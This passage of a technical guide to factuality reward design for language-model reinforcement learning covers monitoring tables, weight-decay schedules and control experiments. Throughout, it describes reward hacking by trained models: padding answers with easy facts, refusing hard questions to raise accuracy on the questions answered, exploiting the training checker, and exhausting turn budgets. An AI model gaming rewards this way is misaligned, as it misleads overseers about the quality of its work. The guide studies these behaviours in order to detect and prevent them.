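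A response's total reward is of little use for testing methods that directly set each token's weight in the update. For these methods, one can insert the same true but irrelevant sentence into several good and bad responses to one prompt and average the weight it receives. If that average is higher than the average for a neutral sentence in the same place, training will favour irrelevant facts.

The real checker may make small changes hard to detect. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* ran the VeriScore program twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Two of its authors also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, 97% of the program's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. Penalties for rejected claims therefore need more checking by hand than rewards for accepted ones.

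### Checking the end condition

If claim checks are only an aid to another objective, every entry in the reward columns should be 0. A designer can test this by leaving out the task reward, adding up the claim rewards for each of many responses to the same prompt, and subtracting the smallest total from the largest. Under the per-claim design, the totals for the original answer and its seven edited versions range from 0 for the refusal to 3 for the version without the false sentence. Subtracting each response's accumulated claim rewards at the end would bring every total to 0.

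With a KL penalty of strength 0.01, a leftover difference of even 0.0005 between two responses' totals changes the odds between them by about 5%. The program should therefore calculate the closing deduction from the rewards it actually gave, without running the checker again.

The sample should include responses that reached the length limit. If the program puts the deduction on the end-of-text token, a response without that token keeps all its claim rewards, so the model can get a higher reward by not finishing.

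### What to track during training

Some problems appear only once the model starts adapting to the reward. Scoring its responses to a fixed set of prompts at every checkpoint, and comparing them with the untrained model's responses, can reveal these problems.

| Measure | Warning pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| True and false claims per answer | True claims rise, but answers cover no more of the required points | Padding with easy facts |
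| Length | Tokens per claim rise | Wordier claims earn more |
| Refusals | Refusals rise along with accuracy on answered prompts | The model is avoiding hard questions |
| Relevance | The share of relevant claims falls as the reward rises | Off-topic facts earn credit |
| Repetition | More claims follow from others in the same answer | The same fact earns credit twice |
| Share of tokens inside claims | It nears 100%, or falls sharply | Explanations are disappearing, or the extractor is missing claims |
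| Entropy (how varied the next-token choices are) | It falls or rises sharply | The model is settling on a template, or the updates are too strong |
| Distance from the reference model | It grows while independent scores stall | The model is exploiting the reward |
| Score from a separate checker | It falls while the training reward rises | The model is exploiting the training checker |
| People's preferences | They prefer answers from an earlier checkpoint | The reward leaves out something they value |

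Most of these measures can mislead when read alone. In a shared comparison, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tested FLAME, a method that trains on pairs of answers ranked by factual accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 18.1% to 21.5%. Accuracy on all questions fell from 3.4% to 3.2%, because the model declined 85.1% of them instead of 81.2%. How answers without claims are scored can matter even more. For one model that wrote very short answers, average precision on open-ended instructions was 0.10 if answers without claims counted as 0 and 0.78 if they were left out.

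A separate checker helps most if it uses different evidence as well as a different model. When the same study checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for methods that wrote long answers, and their ranking changed. The level of any one score is therefore not very informative, and it is more useful to track how each score changes from checkpoint to checkpoint. Automatic relevance labels were right for 99% of the claims they kept but only 55% of those they removed, so someone should read the removed claims before concluding that a model is padding.

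Testing the model on tasks that the reward doesn't cover also helps. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B only for responses with no unsupported sentences, and its win rate in creative writing fell from 20.8% to 10.8%. The effects of their different rewards appeared within about the first hundred training steps, early enough to stop a bad run.

### When the process reward rises and the outcome falls

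The most important warning pattern is a training reward that rises while results fall, which Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) recorded in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers with software tools. The tasks, which they call Fine Cut, were choosing, ordering and trimming shots, and adding sound and transitions. An outcome reward scored the finished edit. A separate judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each turn +1 for verified progress, 0 for routine work and −1 for an error. They normalised these turn scores, multiplied them by $\lambda = 0.5$, and added each one to its turn's GRPO weight.

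The process reward kept rising throughout the run, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The model went on gathering evidence without committing to an edit, and after 50 updates 44.1% of its test attempts ran out of budget. In a second run, Zhao and colleagues reduced $\lambda$ to zero between updates 20 and 30:

$$\lambda_u=0.5\left(1-\frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3$$

The weight is 0.36 at update 21, 0.06 at update 25, and 0 from update 30 on.

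| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Turns | Tool calls | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 41.7 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Process weight fixed | 0.334 | 0.239 | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Process weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

Each row comes from a single training run, and the team chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the first run's curves. But the second run started from the first run's checkpoint at update 20, so the two runs differ only after that point. That makes it fairly likely that reducing the weight prevented most of the damage. The evidence that process rewards helped is weaker, since nearly all their advantage over the outcome reward came from Fine Cut. On the other three kinds of task, the average was 0.568 with process rewards and 0.559 with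 the outcome reward.

The failure may come from how the process scores are used in training. Each turn is compared with the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task, so a useful inspection can score as well at turn 90 as at turn 10, even though an attempt must end by turn 100. The process score doesn't penalize using up the turn budget. Claim rewards can cause the same problem if they keep rewarding background facts as the answer approaches its length limit.

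### Why reducing the weight works, and what it leaves behind

An older method shows why temporary guidance can be safe. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, call it policy-invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. For each action $a$ in situation $s$, the learner keeps one estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the task reward to come and another, $H(s,a)$, of the advice reward to come. When it isn't exploring at random, it chooses the action with the highest

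$$Q(s,a)+\xi\,H(s,a)$$

The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and shrinks after each episode until it reaches 0. The advice changes which actions the learner tries, but the learner trains $Q$ only on the task reward. Once $\xi$ is 0, the advice no longer affects any choice, and the learner can learn the best policy for the task no matter how bad the advice was.

Behboudian and colleagues tested this in a tiny grid where the advice rewarded moves away from the goal. PIES still found the shortest route, while an earlier method that built a potential from the same advice did not. With good advice, PIES learned faster than a learner without advice on a larger grid and on a pole-balancing task. In the tiny grid, PIES worked best when it removed bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. A designer who doesn't know how good a claim checker is can't tune the schedule that way, so removing the advice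 quickly is safer.

Reducing a claim weight during language-model training relies on a similar argument. At update $u$, the objective is roughly

$$J_{\text{answer}}+\lambda_u J_{\text{claims}}$$

where $J_{\text{answer}}$ and $J_{\text{claims}}$ are the expected answer and claim rewards. When $\lambda_u$ reaches 0, the best policy is the one that maximises the answer reward, whatever the earlier weights were. A large claim bonus early in training therefore leaves the final best policy alone, while a small bonus kept to the end may change it. This remedy needs an answer reward to fall back on. If the claim score is the whole objective, reducing its weight to zero just ends training.

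The guarantee for PIES doesn't carry over completely. In PIES, the advice never enters $Q$, so there is nothing to unlearn. Zhao and colleagues trained the policy itself on the process scores, and the habits it learned remain until the outcome reward removes them. After 20 updates on the outcome reward alone, their model still made almost twice as many tool calls as the one trained only on outcomes. Some of those calls may have been useful, since their model also scored higher.

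A model trained with claim rewards might keep padding its answers after the claim reward's weight reaches zero. If padded and concise answers are equally correct, the answer reward doesn't favour the concise ones. If every sampled answer is padded, training has no concise answers to compare them with. A KL penalty does pull the model back towards the reference model's mix of padded and concise answers. Without one, the designer has to penalise padding directly or return to a checkpoint from before it appeared. The run should also continue long enough after the weight reaches zero to show whether the padding fades.

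### Revising the reward after a short trial

A designer can also look for these patterns in a short trial run and rewrite the reward before the full run. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) automated this for simple simulated tasks. A language model writes a reward function, an agent trains on it for 500 episodes, and a program checks for warning signs. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggests that the agent is collecting rewards without finishing the task. A reward and a success rate both below 0.1 suggest that the added rewards are too weak. The language model then receives its old code, the results and any warnings, and rewrites the function, up to three times.

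In one case, the reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward in a game where the agent had to find a key and open a door. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. Across ten runs of this game, success averaged 58.3% with the first reward function and 97.6% with the revised one.

The controls make the warnings look less important. The language model's success rate was 87.6% when it received the same numbers and a general list of common failures but no specific warnings, and 68.6% when it received the numbers alone. In a stricter comparison, the first attempt and the revision used the same detailed instructions, and none of six tests of the revision's benefit remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

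The warnings could also do harm. In running tasks with no yes-or-no measure of success, the program always recorded a success rate of zero and reported reward hacking, so the language model removed useful parts of the reward. A trial of a claim-based reward therefore needs a real measure of success, such as coverage of required points, and warning thresholds tested on runs already known to be good or bad. The thresholds from these experiments won't transfer to language models because the experiments used small agents trained with PPO.

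### Controls for token placement

If a model trained with claim-based rewards beats one trained on answer rewards alone, the advantage could come from the claim verdicts, the tokens they were applied to, extra computing power, or chance. The following runs help separate these explanations. They should use the same checker and KL penalty, equally careful tuning, and several random seeds.

| Run | Claim rewards |
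|---|---|
| Answer only | None |
| Answer only, longer | None, with training extended to match the full method's computing time |
| Last token | The full method's total, all on the last token |
| Even spread | The full method's total, divided equally among all tokens |
| Shuffled | The full method's rewards, reassigned at random among the claims in each response |
| Full method | Each reward on its own claim |

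Comparing the last-token run with the answer-only run measures the effect of adding claim scores to the objective, and comparing the full method with the last-token run measures the effect of where those scores are placed. The shuffled run tests whether rewards need to match their claims or any uneven pattern would work as well. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), which trains models that act over several turns, includes several of these controls. It shuffles credits among a model's actions in one run and spreads them evenly in another. It also gives a baseline 188 updates instead of 150 to match the full method's computing time.

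Other experiments suggest that much of a gain can come from where scores are assigned. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports success rates on simulated household tasks of 85.9% with one score per attempt, 88.5% with shuffled step scores and 96.9% with each score on its own step. Most of the improvement therefore depended on matching scores to steps. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026), adding step scores to an outcome reward raised accuracy by 2.6 points, and dividing each step's score among the tokens responsible raised it by another 3.2.

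A shuffled run can't replace the last-token or even-spread run, because shuffling may put penalties on true claims and make training worse than a single score would. The full method could then beat the shuffled run without being better than plain GRPO.

When rewards come from claim checks, the shuffle must also keep each response's total reward the same. Suppose every token of a claim gets +1 if the claim is judged true and −1 if it is judged false. Swapping the verdicts of a true 20-token claim and a false 10-token claim then changes their total from +10 to −10. To avoid this, one can shuffle verdicts only among claims of equal length, or put each claim's whole reward on its last token before shuffling.
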